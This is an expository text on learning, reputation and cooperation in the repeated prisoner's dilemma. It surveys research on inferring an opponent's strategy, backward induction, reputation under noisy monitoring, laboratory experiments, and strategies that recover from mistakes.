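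*Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) splits the task into finding the best strategy against a given automaton and inferring the automaton from its moves. Finding the best strategy is easier. Because play against a fixed automaton eventually repeats, a patient player needs to find the loop of states with the highest average payoff and steer the automaton into it. Against tit-for-two-tats, that means cheating every other week, which was Ben's old plan.

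Inference is harder because many machines fit any record. A record of twenty good parcels from Ann fits the one-state machine that always cooperates, but it also fits tit-for-tat, grim trigger and countless larger machines. A learner that picks the smallest machine consistent with the record will conclude that Ann always cooperates and start defecting. Defecting tests that conclusion, but the learner does it without weighing what it might lose.

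Some other rule has to break the tie. Piccolo and Squillero's program, Laran, evolves a population of fifty candidate machines during the match. It scores each candidate on how well it reproduces the partner's past moves and, with much less weight, on how well it would do against a set of standard opponents. Piccolo and Squillero added the second score because a machine can reproduce the whole record and still predict nothing. In effect, Laran breaks ties by assuming that its partner is competent. That assumption makes sense for a cooperative record, since a competent partner is more likely to retaliate, but it would be a poor guide to a partner who really was naive.

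In their later work, Carmel and Markovitch include exploration in the learner's planning. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997), they report that a learner of this kind beat both fixed strategies and reinforcement learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that exploring significantly improved its results. In *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (1998), the learner keeps a probability distribution over several machines and evaluates each move by how much it adds to the expected payoff in the long run. Ben's probing calculation is a small case of the same method.

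How well exploration does depends on which other strategies are playing. Prentner (2020), in *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested a learner called PREDICTOR that estimates how likely its partner is to cooperate after each possible outcome of the previous round, starting every estimate at one half. In each round, it compares the best two-round total that begins with cooperation with the best that begins with defection. Against a known tit-for-tat player who is about to cooperate, cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6, so PREDICTOR cooperates. It repeats the comparison every round, so it never carries out the planned defection. Against a partner known to always cooperate, the totals are 8 and 10, so it defects.

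PREDICTOR won a tournament of ten strategies with an average of 2.547 a round, ahead of generous tit-for-tat on 2.494. Matches lasted 200 rounds, and PREDICTOR chose its first twenty moves at random. Against tit-for-tat, it mostly defected at first, then alternated for a while and finally settled into steady cooperation. None of its opponents played grim trigger. Twenty random moves would almost certainly include a defection, after which grim trigger would defect for the rest of the match and PREDICTOR would earn at most 1 a round. Its win is good evidence that exploration is worthwhile against partners who forgive or who never cooperated much.

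### Why an unforgiving machine defeats trial and error

To learn by trial how Ann's machine works, Ben has to try one move in a given state, watch the result, and later return to the same state to try the other move. With tit-for-tat he can do this as often as he likes, since one good parcel restores the cooperating state. Grim trigger gives him only one trial, because once he has defected and learned that it was a mistake, he can't return to the cooperating state to use that knowledge.

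In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang call strategies of this kind "vengeful". Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet had earlier excluded them by considering only automata in which every state can be reached from every other. They proved that a single computable strategy does as well as possible, in the long run, against every such automaton. Fortnow and Whang allow vengeful automata, but require only that, after some finite number of opening rounds, the learner do as well as any strategy that made the same opening moves.

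They showed that a computable strategy can meet this standard against every finite automaton. But the standard is lenient. A learner who sets off grim trigger during the grace period and then defects forever still counts as a success, because defecting is the best option left. It earns 1 a round, while a player who cooperated without trying to infer its partner's strategy would have earned 3.

Even if a learner can recover from its mistakes, it may take too long to infer its partner's strategy. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton that defects until the learner plays a particular secret sequence of moves, and then cooperates for as long as the learner defects. With *n* states, the sequence can be *n* − 1 moves long. Whatever method the learner uses, there is some sequence that it won't play in its first 2^(*n* − 1) moves, and until it does, it earns at most 1 a round. With 21 states, this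 can last for more than a million rounds.

Fortnow and Whang trace the difficulty to the payoffs. In Matching Pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and one player wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A player who can predict the next move earns the same whichever move it is, so the partner cannot reward or punish that player. In this game, a learner can master any deterministic finite automaton in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the automaton's size. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most Ben can earn in a round is 5 if Ann cooperates and 1 if she defects, and she can make her cooperation depend on anything he did earlier.

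Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996), in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*, attached the secret sequence to a strategy that offers a fair deal. Their machine has a "consensus cycle" that gives both players an agreed average payoff. Any departure from the cycle leads into a chain of punishing states, which the partner can leave only by playing a specific, randomly chosen sequence of moves. A partner who doesn't know the agreed cycle will almost certainly stray from it and then need exponential time to learn the way out. If the agreement were to cooperate every week, a partner would get trapped only if it experimented with defecting.

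Mor and colleagues also found a class of machines that Ben could learn in polynomial time. Each machine has one consensus cycle and one punishment chain, groups identical states together, and lets its partner escape punishment by cooperating for long enough. Fewer than 24*Q*³ such machines have *Q* states or fewer, so Ben can list them and rule them out one by one. The simplicity of Ann's rule keeps the list short and lets Ben recover from a wrong guess.

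Powers and Shoham instead make partners learnable by limiting how far back their memory goes. If Ann responds only to Ben's last *k* moves, then after he sends *k* good parcels, his earlier moves no longer affect hers, and he can start a new experiment. The same approach works if she also responds to her own past moves, provided she gives every move some minimum probability after every history. Grim trigger meets neither condition. As a memory-one strategy, it depends on Ann's own last move, and she never cooperates again after a defection. To include it, Powers and Shoham would have to lower the target to what a player can still earn after an exploratory opening.

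Their algorithm, Manipulator, comes within a small margin of the best response to any partner who meets these conditions. The training period it needs grows exponentially with *k* and gets longer as the partner's rarest move gets rarer. For example, if Ann forgives one bad parcel in a hundred, Ben will need about a hundred punished weeks to distinguish her from someone who never forgives.

In tests across many kinds of game, Manipulator did best in nearly every one. Each match lasted 200,000 rounds, but Powers and Shoham scored only the last 20,000, which leaves out all the payoff lost to exploring. For Ben, those losses are most of what matters, because at *w* = 0.9 everything after the twentieth week carries only 12% of the weight of the whole game. In the prisoner's dilemma, Manipulator did worse than Godfather, a program that plays its part in a mutually profitable outcome and punishes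 its partner until the partner does the same. Powers and Shoham thought Godfather sent partners a clearer message because it never explored.

### When both players are learning

All these methods treat Ann's strategy as fixed while Ben learns it. If Ann is also learning Ben's strategy, her moves depend on what she has concluded about him, and each is trying to infer a strategy that includes the other's learning.

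In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) modeled players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies, update them by Bayes's rule and play a best response to them. They proved that if these beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually chose, both players will eventually predict the course of play accurately, and play will come to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. It is enough for each player to give the other's true strategy some positive prior probability, however small.

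A simple case shows why a small probability is enough. Suppose Ann's strategy involves no chance and Ben gave it a prior of 1%. The probability he assigns to her whole sequence of moves, given his own, can never fall below 1%, because her true strategy predicts every move correctly. That probability is also the product of his weekly forecasts for the moves she made. Each week in which he gave her actual move a probability of one half or less at least halves the product, so there can be at most six such weeks before a seventh would take it below 1%. Because the product can't fall below that limit, his forecasts must also approach certainty in the long run.

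Ben learns to predict the course of play, but he may never learn Ann's strategy. If he believes there is a 98% chance that she plays tit-for-tat and a 2% chance that she always cooperates, he won't probe. Every parcel will then arrive as he predicted, and his beliefs will never change. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation either, since permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium.

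John Nachbar objects to the assumption about priors. Ann's true strategy is a best response to her own beliefs, so Ben has no particular reason to have thought of it. No prior lets him predict every possible strategy, because for any way of forecasting Ann's next move, there is a strategy that does whatever the forecast makes less likely. He has to concentrate on a smaller set of strategies, and his own best response may lie outside the set that Ann is considering.

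*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) shows how two players who try to learn each other's strategy can each choose one that the other had ruled out. In its Matching Pennies example, each player believes that the other always shows heads, always shows tails or tosses a fair coin every time. Either player could learn to predict any of the three. But a player who expects to learn which it is will want to watch first and then respond, which none of the three strategies does. Adding more complicated strategies to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the best response to the longer list is more complicated still.

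In the published version, Nachbar (1997) shows that this happens in many repeated games whenever the players' beliefs are diverse in a sense he calls neutral, which roughly means that neither player's list favours strategies that happen to fit an equilibrium. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003), also by Nachbar, extends the result to players who randomise and who only approximately maximise their payoffs. The result does not apply to some beliefs, but those beliefs already contain much of the equilibrium that learning was supposed to explain.

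Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's requirement is too strong, because players need to be able to learn only the strategies that would be optimal for their partners. He shows that under this weaker requirement, players can rationally learn an equilibrium in a class of games that includes coordination games, where both players gain by matching each other's choices.

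In stating his result for players of any patience, Nachbar singles out Matching Pennies, rock-paper-scissors and Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes. The same problem is easy to construct in the prisoner's dilemma. Let *w* be 0.9, and suppose Ann and Ben each believe that the other always cooperates with probability 20% and plays tit-for-tat with probability 80%. Probing is worth about 33.1 to each of them, so both defect in the first week. But both of the strategies they considered possible open with cooperation, so each player has now seen a move to which they gave probability zero. They can't use Bayes's rule to update their beliefs, because it would require dividing by zero.

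If both agents had assigned a 2% probability to their partner always cooperating, instead of 20%, neither would have probed, and tit-for-tat would have been a best response to their beliefs. They would have cooperated forever and correctly predicted each other's moves. The same would have happened even if both would have kept cooperating after any defection, because neither would have defected to find out.

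## Cooperation that depends on not knowing the partner's type

A player who imitates tit-for-tat leaves the same record as a real tit-for-tat player for as long as the imitation lasts. Ann may be as selfish as Ben and send good parcels only because he might take her for a trader who returns whatever she gets. Their cooperation would then depend on his uncertainty about her type, and it could end if he got better at inferring it. This is clearest in games with a known last round, where two players who know each other to be selfish can't cooperate.

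### Backward induction

Suppose Ann and Ben will exchange parcels once a week for exactly ten weeks, and both know it. Each cares only about their own total, without discounting. Both will defect in week ten, so neither has a reason to cooperate in week nine, or in any earlier week. Reasoning from the last round back to the first like this is called backward induction. If both follow it, each ends up with 10 instead of the 30 they would get by cooperating every week.

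The argument requires common knowledge that both players are selfish, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. To defect in week nine, Ben must expect Ann to defect in week ten whatever he does, so he has to know that she is selfish. To defect in week eight, he must also expect her to defect in week nine, so he has to know that she knows he is selfish. Each earlier week adds another layer of knowledge about what the other knows. The argument also requires common knowledge of the number of rounds, and *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from this is enough to make cooperation possible.

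### Why a selfish player imitates tit-for-tat

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) kept the known last round but made one player slightly unsure of the other's type. In their main model, Ben is selfish and Ann knows it. Ann is a tit-for-tat player with probability ε and selfish otherwise, and only she knows which. Both see every move, and neither discounts future payoffs. The paper uses sequential equilibrium, in which every move is optimal from that point on, given beliefs that follow Bayes's rule wherever it applies.

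Kreps and colleagues rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. Defecting on a cooperator then earns *a*, and cooperating with a defector earns *b*, where *a* > 1, *b* < 0 and *a* + *b* < 2. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, *a* = 2 and *b* = −0.5.

1. Once it is common knowledge that Ann is selfish, backward induction takes over and both earn 0 in every remaining round.
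2. A selfish Ann exposes herself if she defects after Ben has cooperated or cooperates after he has defected, because a tit-for-tat player does neither.
3. With *n* rounds left, Ben can cooperate until Ann defects and then defect for the rest of the game. If he cooperated in the previous round, this earns him at least ε*n* + *b* on average, since he gets 1 a round from a tit-for-tat player and suffers *b* at most once from a selfish one. If he has just defected, he must first accept a punishment, and the minimum is ε(*n* − 1) + 2*b*.
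4. A selfish Ann can play tit-for-tat too, and a tit-for-tat player never finishes more than *a* − *b* behind. She can therefore count on at least ε(*n* − 1) + 3*b* − *a*.
5. If she defects on a cooperating Ben, she gets *a* now and 0 afterwards. If she keeps up the imitation, she gets at worst *b* now and ε(*n* − 2) + 3*b* − *a* from the remaining rounds. Imitation is therefore better whenever

*n* > (2*a* − 4*b* + 2ε)/ε.

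Until that point, both types of Ann behave identically, so Ben learns nothing and still gives tit-for-tat a probability of ε. He might defect occasionally himself, but each time costs him something, and he won't give up more than the amount he could have secured by cooperating. Kreps and colleagues conclude that the number of rounds in which either player defects is at most

(2*a* − 4*b* + 2ε)/ε + 2(2*a* − 5*b* + 2ε)/(ε*m*),

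where *m* is the smaller of 2 − *a* − *b* and 1. The length of the game doesn't appear in this formula. With our payoffs and ε = 0.1, the two terms are 62 and 268, so at most 330 rounds include a defection. In a game of 10,000 rounds, Ann and Ben cooperate with each other in at least 9,670, although there's a 90% chance that both are selfish.

A tighter limit holds for equilibria where no other equilibrium would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In these, neither player defects while more than 1 + (2*a* − 4*b* + 2ε)/ε rounds remain, which is 63 rounds at ε = 0.1 and 603 at ε = 0.01. These are worst-case figures, and Kreps and colleagues point out how loose they are. With *a* = 1.5, *b* = −1 and a partner who is certain to play tit-for-tat, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although it should occur only in the last one.

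### A game of three parcels

A three-week game is short enough to solve completely. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1, 0 again and Ben thinks there's a 70% chance that Ann plays tit-for-tat.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Ben's total | Ann's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's moves | C | C | D | | |
| Ann's moves if she plays tit-for-tat | C | C | C | 11 | 6 |
| Ann's moves if she is selfish | C | D | D | 4 | 9 |

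Ben defects in week three regardless of what happened earlier, so a selfish Ann has no reason to keep imitating tit-for-tat in week two. Ben knows this but still cooperates in week two, because if Ann is a tit-for-tat player, she will then cooperate in week three and he can collect 5 by defecting. Over the last two weeks, cooperating and then defecting earns him 5.9 on average, compared with 4.8 for defecting twice.

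In week one, a selfish Ann cooperates because it earns her 9 in total, compared with 7 if she defects and reveals that she is selfish. Ben expects 8.9 if he opens with cooperation and 8.8 if he opens with defection, so he slightly prefers to cooperate. In a game this short, he must be at least two-thirds sure that Ann is playing tit-for-tat before he will open with cooperation. In a longer game, he would do so on a much weaker suspicion, because he has more rounds of mutual cooperation to lose.

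Suppose that someone announces Ann's type before the first parcel. If she plays tit-for-tat, nothing changes. If she is selfish, both defect in all three weeks and earn 3 each. Ann then loses 6 points, and Ben loses 1, because he would have earned 4 if she had imitated tit-for-tat. Ben would therefore be better off without the announcement. His expected total before he hears it is 8.6.

Ben would do better to learn secretly that Ann is selfish. He could then defect in week one, while she was still cooperating, and finish with 7. In a long game, however, he would gain more by hiding what he knew. Kreps and colleagues consider a version in which Ben almost certainly knows that Ann is selfish, but she isn't sure that he knows. She plays tit-for-tat until near the end, hoping to deceive him, and he acts as if he is deceived because he also profits from the cooperation. Cooperation survives even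 if she knows that he knows, as long as he isn't sure that she does. This kind of cooperation ends when Ann's selfishness becomes common knowledge, not merely when Ben infers it.

The result also depends on what the players are unsure about. In a second model, each player thinks there's a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to cheating. If both have this doubt, they can cooperate until the last few rounds in equilibrium, but only if each expects the other to, and there are other equilibria in which they don't. If only one player has the doubt, both defect throughout. Tit-for-tat gives a stronger result because it makes Ann's later moves depend on Ben's earlier ones, so he has a reason to cooperate even if nobody expects him to.

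### Reputation with a stream of customers

A reputation can also be valuable in a game with no last round. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, study a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing all earlier play. The long-lived player might be a commitment type, who follows one fixed strategy whatever it earns. The relevant strategy is the "Stackelberg strategy", the single fixed action the player would most like to commit to.

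In the prisoner's dilemma, this does Ann no good. A customer who will never return defects whatever Ann is committed to, so her best commitment is to defect. A reputation for honesty is valuable only if the customer's best response to honesty is to trust her. The example game in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) has this feature. We can read it as Ann choosing between good stock and rubbish, while the customer chooses between a large and a small order. Ann's payoff is listed first.

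| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| **Good stock** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Rubbish** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Sending rubbish always earns Ann 1 more in the current week than sending good stock, so in a single round she sends rubbish and the customer orders little. If she could commit to good stock, customers would place large orders and she'd earn her Stackelberg payoff of 2 every week.

Suppose customers initially think there is a 5% chance that Ann is an honest type who always sends good stock. A customer places a small order only if she thinks the chance of good stock is at most one half. If good stock arrives anyway, Bayes's rule at least doubles the probability that Ann is the honest type. This can happen at most four times, since four doublings take 5% to 80% and a fifth would take it past 100%. A selfish Ann who always sends good stock therefore receives at most four small orders.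 Even if those are her first four orders, she averages at least 2*w*⁴ a week, which is 1.31 at *w* = 0.9 and 1.92 at *w* = 0.99. Since she could always do this, no Nash equilibrium can give her less.

Levine and Fudenberg prove the general version. If the commitment type has any positive prior probability, the long-lived player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium has a lower bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as the discount factor approaches 1. Their proof assumes that both sides move simultaneously. If Ann's customers could first decide whether to order, those who didn't would never find out what she would have sent, and only a weaker result would hold. As *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) emphasises, the result also requires Ann to be extremely patient, because she has to expect enough later trade to make up for her early losses.

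### Why reputations fade when customers see noisy reports

If customers see exactly what Ann sends, she can keep her reputation forever. One parcel of rubbish would expose her, so the fear of losing all later large orders can keep her honest. Cripps and colleagues show that this changes if customers see only noisy public reports. Suppose good stock gets a good report 90% of the time and rubbish gets one 30% of the time. A bad report could then be bad luck, so customers can't treat it as proof that Ann is selfish.

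Their theorem makes three assumptions. Every report must be possible after every action. Given enough reports, their frequencies must reveal which action Ann repeats. Customers must have a single best response to the commitment type's action, and that action must not be a selfish Ann's best reply to the customers' response. Under these assumptions, if Ann is selfish, the probability that customers assign to the commitment type converges to zero with probability 1 in every Nash equilibrium, at any fixed discount factor below 1.

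Suppose, to the contrary, that customers remained uncertain for ever. The reports would then have to look the same in the long run whichever type Ann was, since otherwise customers would learn to tell the types apart. Customers would therefore expect a selfish Ann to behave just like the honest trader, and would place large orders. But if one more report could hardly change what customers believed, Ann would lose almost nothing by sending rubbish. She would start to cheat, and the reports would then differ by type.

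Customers' confidence can fall slowly. Suppose they are 95% sure that Ann is honest, and expect her to cheat one week in ten if she isn't. A bad report lowers their confidence only to about 92%, which is why cheating is so tempting. If she cheats at that rate, their confidence takes about 340 weekly reports, on average, to fall to 5%.

Fudenberg and Levine had extended their result to noisy signals in 1992. The two theorems are compatible because they hold different things fixed. Fudenberg and Levine fix the customers' initial belief and then make Ann patient enough to profit from it, measuring her payoff from the start of the game. Cripps and colleagues fix her patience and let time pass until the belief is too weak for her to profit from it.

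Even then, some honest dealing can survive. Play comes to resemble an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows that Ann is selfish. With the report probabilities above, a patient Ann can average anything from 1 to about 1.83 in such an equilibrium, because customers can still respond to her latest reports. She loses only what she gained from customers thinking she might be a different type. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a lasting reputation needs something that keeps renewing doubt about the seller's type, such as the chance that a business might change hands without its customers noticing.

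### How people play when they know the last round

People in experiments cooperate far more in finite games than backward induction predicts, but researchers disagree about why. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model of Kreps and colleagues directly and found that it predicted play well. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, found that reputation-building didn't fit play in either single-round or repeated games, and that altruism didn't explain play in the repeated games.

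Earlier studies also disagreed about whether experience makes people defect sooner. In Andreoni and Miller's ten-round games, the average first defection moved from round 1.5 in the first game to round 5.5 in the last, whereas people learning backward induction would be expected to defect earlier over time. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one to find out why the results differed.

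Their subjects were New York University undergraduates, who played 20 or 30 games each and changed partners at random between games. Each game lasted four or eight rounds, and the subjects knew which. The payoff was 51 for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. T was 87 and S was 5 in the "difficult" version, compared with 63 and 22 in the "easy" version. The table compares games 1–15 with games 16–30.

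| Version | Cooperation in round one | Cooperation in the last round | Average round of first defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 29.1% → 19.5% | 4.1% → 3.2% | 1.5 → 1.3 |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 49.3% → 57.1% | 7.9% → 4.0% | 2.8 → 3.1 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 49.0% → 45.2% | 10.4% → 3.8% | 1.9 → 1.7 |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 79.7% → 88.2% | 9.0% → 3.0% | 5.3 → 5.3 |

In the easy eight-round game, the average first defection stayed at round 5.3 because two changes cancelled out. Subjects increasingly used threshold strategies, which cooperate with a cooperator until a chosen round and then defect. These strategies fitted 57% of play at first and 89% by the last game, and their spread reduced stray defections in early rounds. But among pairs who both cooperated in round one, the first defection came sooner with experience. Leaving aside round one, the most common round for cooperation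 to break down became earlier by about one round every ten games. Embrey and colleagues found the same growth of threshold strategies in the earlier experiments, which explains how people could seem to be learning to cooperate while also learning to defect sooner.

A longer game encouraged cooperation mainly because it made cooperation worth more. Embrey and colleagues considered a partner who plays either grim trigger or always defect. They calculated how likely a player must think grim trigger is for playing it to be as good as always defecting. This probability is about 41% in both the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game. Players cooperated in the first round at statistically indistinguishable rates in these two games, although the eight-round game requires twice as many steps of backward induction. In the easy eight-round game, the required probability is only 19%.

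To see what more experience would do, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round version, some cooperation survived in the early rounds but was still declining. In the other three versions, it soon fell below 10%. Removing the most cooperative subjects sped up the decline only slightly, which is evidence against the idea that cooperation depends mainly on a few cooperative types. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found a similar pattern in evolutionary simulations, where partial cooperation could last a long time before exploitation eliminated it.

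These subjects kept changing partners, so they were learning how people in general behave. Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, tested what happens when players learn about a particular partner. The player who moved first in each round was shown how the second mover had behaved in an earlier experiment. Overall cooperation rose, though it should have fallen if it depended on hiding one's type. First movers trusted partners with cooperative records more, but didn't trust those with bad records any less.

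In *Play it Again* (Kamei and Putterman, 2016), subjects played a game in which they could choose their partners. When the payoff from cooperating was high and information about partners was good, subjects invested more in a cooperative reputation each time the game restarted, but they also began defecting further from the end.

### When better inference destroys cooperation

Better inference destroys cooperation when it publicly exposes a selfish player who has been imitating a cooperator in a game with a known last round. It also destroys cooperation when a seller's customers learn from noisy reports that she isn't the honest trader they had hoped for, although they may still have other reasons to trade with her.

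In a game with no known end, two selfish players can cooperate without hiding their motives if each follows grim trigger and the discount factor is at least one half. If Ben learns that Ann is selfish, he knows what she wants but not how she will respond to him. If he learns that she will follow tit-for-tat, and his discount factor is at least two-thirds, cooperating is his best response.

Revealing a strategy can create cooperation even in a finite game. Suppose Ann and Ben will exchange only two parcels, one a week, and Ben thinks there's a 20% chance that Ann plays tit-for-tat. Otherwise she is selfish and will defect in both weeks. Cooperating in the first week would raise Ben's expected payoff only if that chance were above one third, so he defects twice. If Ann does play tit-for-tat and can show him her clerk's instructions, he will cooperate in the first week and defect in the second.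 This raises his total payoff from 6 to 8 and hers from 1 to 3.

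## Tit-for-tat when moves are hidden or mistaken

Suppose Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat, each knows the other does, and both are patient enough for cooperation to be a best response. Their trade can still break down if Ben's clerk packs the wrong crate. Ann retaliates by sending a bad crate, and they then take turns retaliating, even though neither meant to cheat and both followed the rule.

### How one mistake becomes a feud

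Each player averages 2.5 points a round while they take turns defecting. This continues until someone makes another mistake. If the player due to defect cooperates instead, both go back to cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects instead, both defect until the next mistake.

To find the long-run average, let *e* be the chance that a player makes the opposite move to the one intended. Every move after the first is a copy of the partner's last move, which was itself a copy of the move before it. A match therefore contains two separate chains of copies, one starting with Ann's first move and the other with Ben's. A move is cooperative if its chain contains an even number of mistakes so far, and in round *t* the chance of that is

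(1 + (1 − 2*e*)^*t*)/2.

This falls towards one half for any nonzero *e*, however small. Since the two chains are independent, all four outcomes become equally common and each player averages 2.25, the same as tit-for-tat earns against a partner who tosses a coin. In *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, Molander (1985) pointed out this drastic loss at arbitrarily low error rates.

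The error rate determines how quickly average payoffs fall. If each player errs 1% of the time, they average 2.46 over 200 rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, which puts most of the weight on roughly the first twenty rounds, they average 2.90. Tournament results fit this pattern. In *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, Au and Nau (2006) report that tit-for-tat still won when Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance of misreading a move, but came sixth of 21 when another researcher reran the second with a 10% chance.

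### Ways to recover, and what they concede

Generous tit-for-tat ends a cycle of retaliation by forgiving defections at random. If both players forgive each defection with probability *g* = 1/3, a mistaken defection leads to two retaliations on average before one of them forgives.

Contrite tit-for-tat tracks each player's standing. A player who defects without provocation loses good standing and regains it by cooperating, and a player in good standing may defect against one who has lost it. If Ann defects by mistake, she cooperates while Ben retaliates once, and both then cooperate. Win-stay, lose-shift also restores cooperation after a mistake. Ann earns 5 from her mistaken defection and defects again, while Ben earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, count it as a loss and switch back to cooperation.

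The table gives undiscounted long-run averages when both players use the same strategy and see every move actually made. Ann's move comes first in each pair, and the last column leaves out errors.

| Strategy | Four weeks from Ann's mistake | Average at 1% errors | Average at 5% errors | What a permanent defector averages against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | DC, CD, DC, CD | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 |
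| Generous tit-for-tat, *g* = 1/3 | DC, then CD and DC in turn until someone forgives | 2.97 | 2.86 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | DC, CD, CC, CC | 2.98 | 2.90 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | DC, DD, CC, CC | 2.95 | 2.78 | 3 |

Errors make generosity slightly riskier. Without them, Ann can forgive up to a third of Ben's defections before he gains by exploiting her. At a 5% error rate, that limit falls to about 30%, because her responses depend less on what Ben does. If she kept *g* = 1/3 at that error rate, Ben would average 2.90 by alternating and 2.86 by cooperating.

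Errors also give Ben a reason to defect when Ann plays win-stay, lose-shift, whereas without errors he is indifferent. At a 5% error rate, he averages 2.93 by always trying to defect, which leaves Ann with 0.68, compared with 2.78 if he plays win-stay, lose-shift himself. Contrite tit-for-tat is no easier to exploit than ordinary tit-for-tat, since it retaliates against Ben's deliberate defections just as it does against his accidental ones.

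In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared these three remedies using tournaments, simulations of changing populations and mathematical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against strategies that hadn't adapted to noise. When the other strategies had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation faster and without the risk of exploitation. They judged that win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

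Contrition, though, requires Ann to know that she slipped and Ben to agree about who is in good standing. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) offers a deterministic rule that needs no shared record of standing, only a memory of the last two rounds, although Ann still has to notice her own mistake. She normally plays tit-for-tat. If she defects by mistake, she switches to anti-tit-for-tat, doing the opposite of Ben's last move until cooperation returns. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* traces the recovery when both players use the rule: DC, DD, CD, CC.

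Recovery also depends on whether the players move at the same time or take turns, and a rule that repairs mistakes in the first case may fail in the second. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, finds that in the turn-taking game one mistake sends two tit-for-tat players into unbroken mutual defection, and two win-stay, lose-shift players into a cycle of six moves that never returns to cooperation. "Firm but fair", which cooperates unless it has just received the sucker's payoff, recovers in the turn-taking game but not in the simultaneous one. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reports that, with errors, every stable cooperative memory-one strategy in the turn-taking game has to randomise after mutual defection.

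### Public and private signals

Game theorists call monitoring imperfect when players see only noisy or partial signals of each other's moves. It is public if both players see the same signals and private if they don't.

Suppose an inspector grades every parcel and posts the grades where both traders can read them. The inspector sometimes gets a grade wrong. Ann and Ben can still agree that a bad grade for Ben means two weeks of rubbish from both sides, followed by a fresh start. The punishment will sometimes follow an honest parcel, but both know when it begins and when it ends. As Mailath and Morris, in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, explain, players with a public history can use it to coordinate what they do next. (Public reports don't stop a seller's reputation from fading, since they gradually reveal her type.)

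Suppose the inspector is gone and 5% of good parcels spoil on the road. Ann sees what arrives at her door, but Ben doesn't. If she opens a bad parcel and believes that he is following a cooperative strategy, she should conclude that the goods spoiled. Ben has probably just received good stock from her, so if she punishes him, he will see an unprovoked defection and may punish her in turn. She would do better to ignore the bad parcel. But if he realises that she will always reason this way, he can send bad goods and she will assume they spoiled on the road.

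Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the difficulty of these games to the players' lack of common information. Sugaya and Takahashi (2010) studied games with two players and two possible public signals, either of which can follow any action. They found that, under a certain regularity condition, no equilibrium based on the public history survives every small change that makes the signals private.

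Private signals are less of an obstacle if they are correlated. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) describe work by Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna on signals that are similar when the players behave alike and diverge when they don't. For example, two firms might each see only their own sales. If those sales normally rise and fall together, a gap between them is evidence that one firm has secretly cut its price, but the firms can find that gap only by comparing figures.

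### Cooperating without knowing what the partner has seen

One solution is to make Ann's guesses about Ben's experience irrelevant. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) defines a belief-free equilibrium as one in which each player's strategy stays optimal whatever the other has seen. A simple way to achieve this is for each player to keep the other exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

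The arithmetic is easiest in the game where sending good stock costs 1 and gives the partner 3. Let *w* be 0.9, and suppose each parcel has a 5% chance of giving the wrong impression, in either direction. Ann always cooperates after a good impression and cooperates with probability *z* after a bad one. If Ben sends good stock, he raises the chance of a good impression by 0.9, and with it her chance of cooperating next week by 0.9(1 − *z*). That is worth 3 to him, discounted by 0.9. He is indifferent if

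0.9 × 0.9 × 3 × (1 − *z*) = 1,

so *z* is about 0.59. Because he gains nothing by either move, he is willing to follow the same rule towards her. Neither needs to guess whether the other thinks a punishment is due, and both cooperate in about 97% of weeks.

Ely and colleagues show that such strategies support a large set of payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, but are too limited to do the same in most other games. *Individual Learning and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games* (Yamamoto, 2012) extends the idea to players who don't initially know the payoffs or how reliable their signals are, and who can't see what the other has learned. In some equilibria, they eventually earn as much as if both had known the truth from the start.

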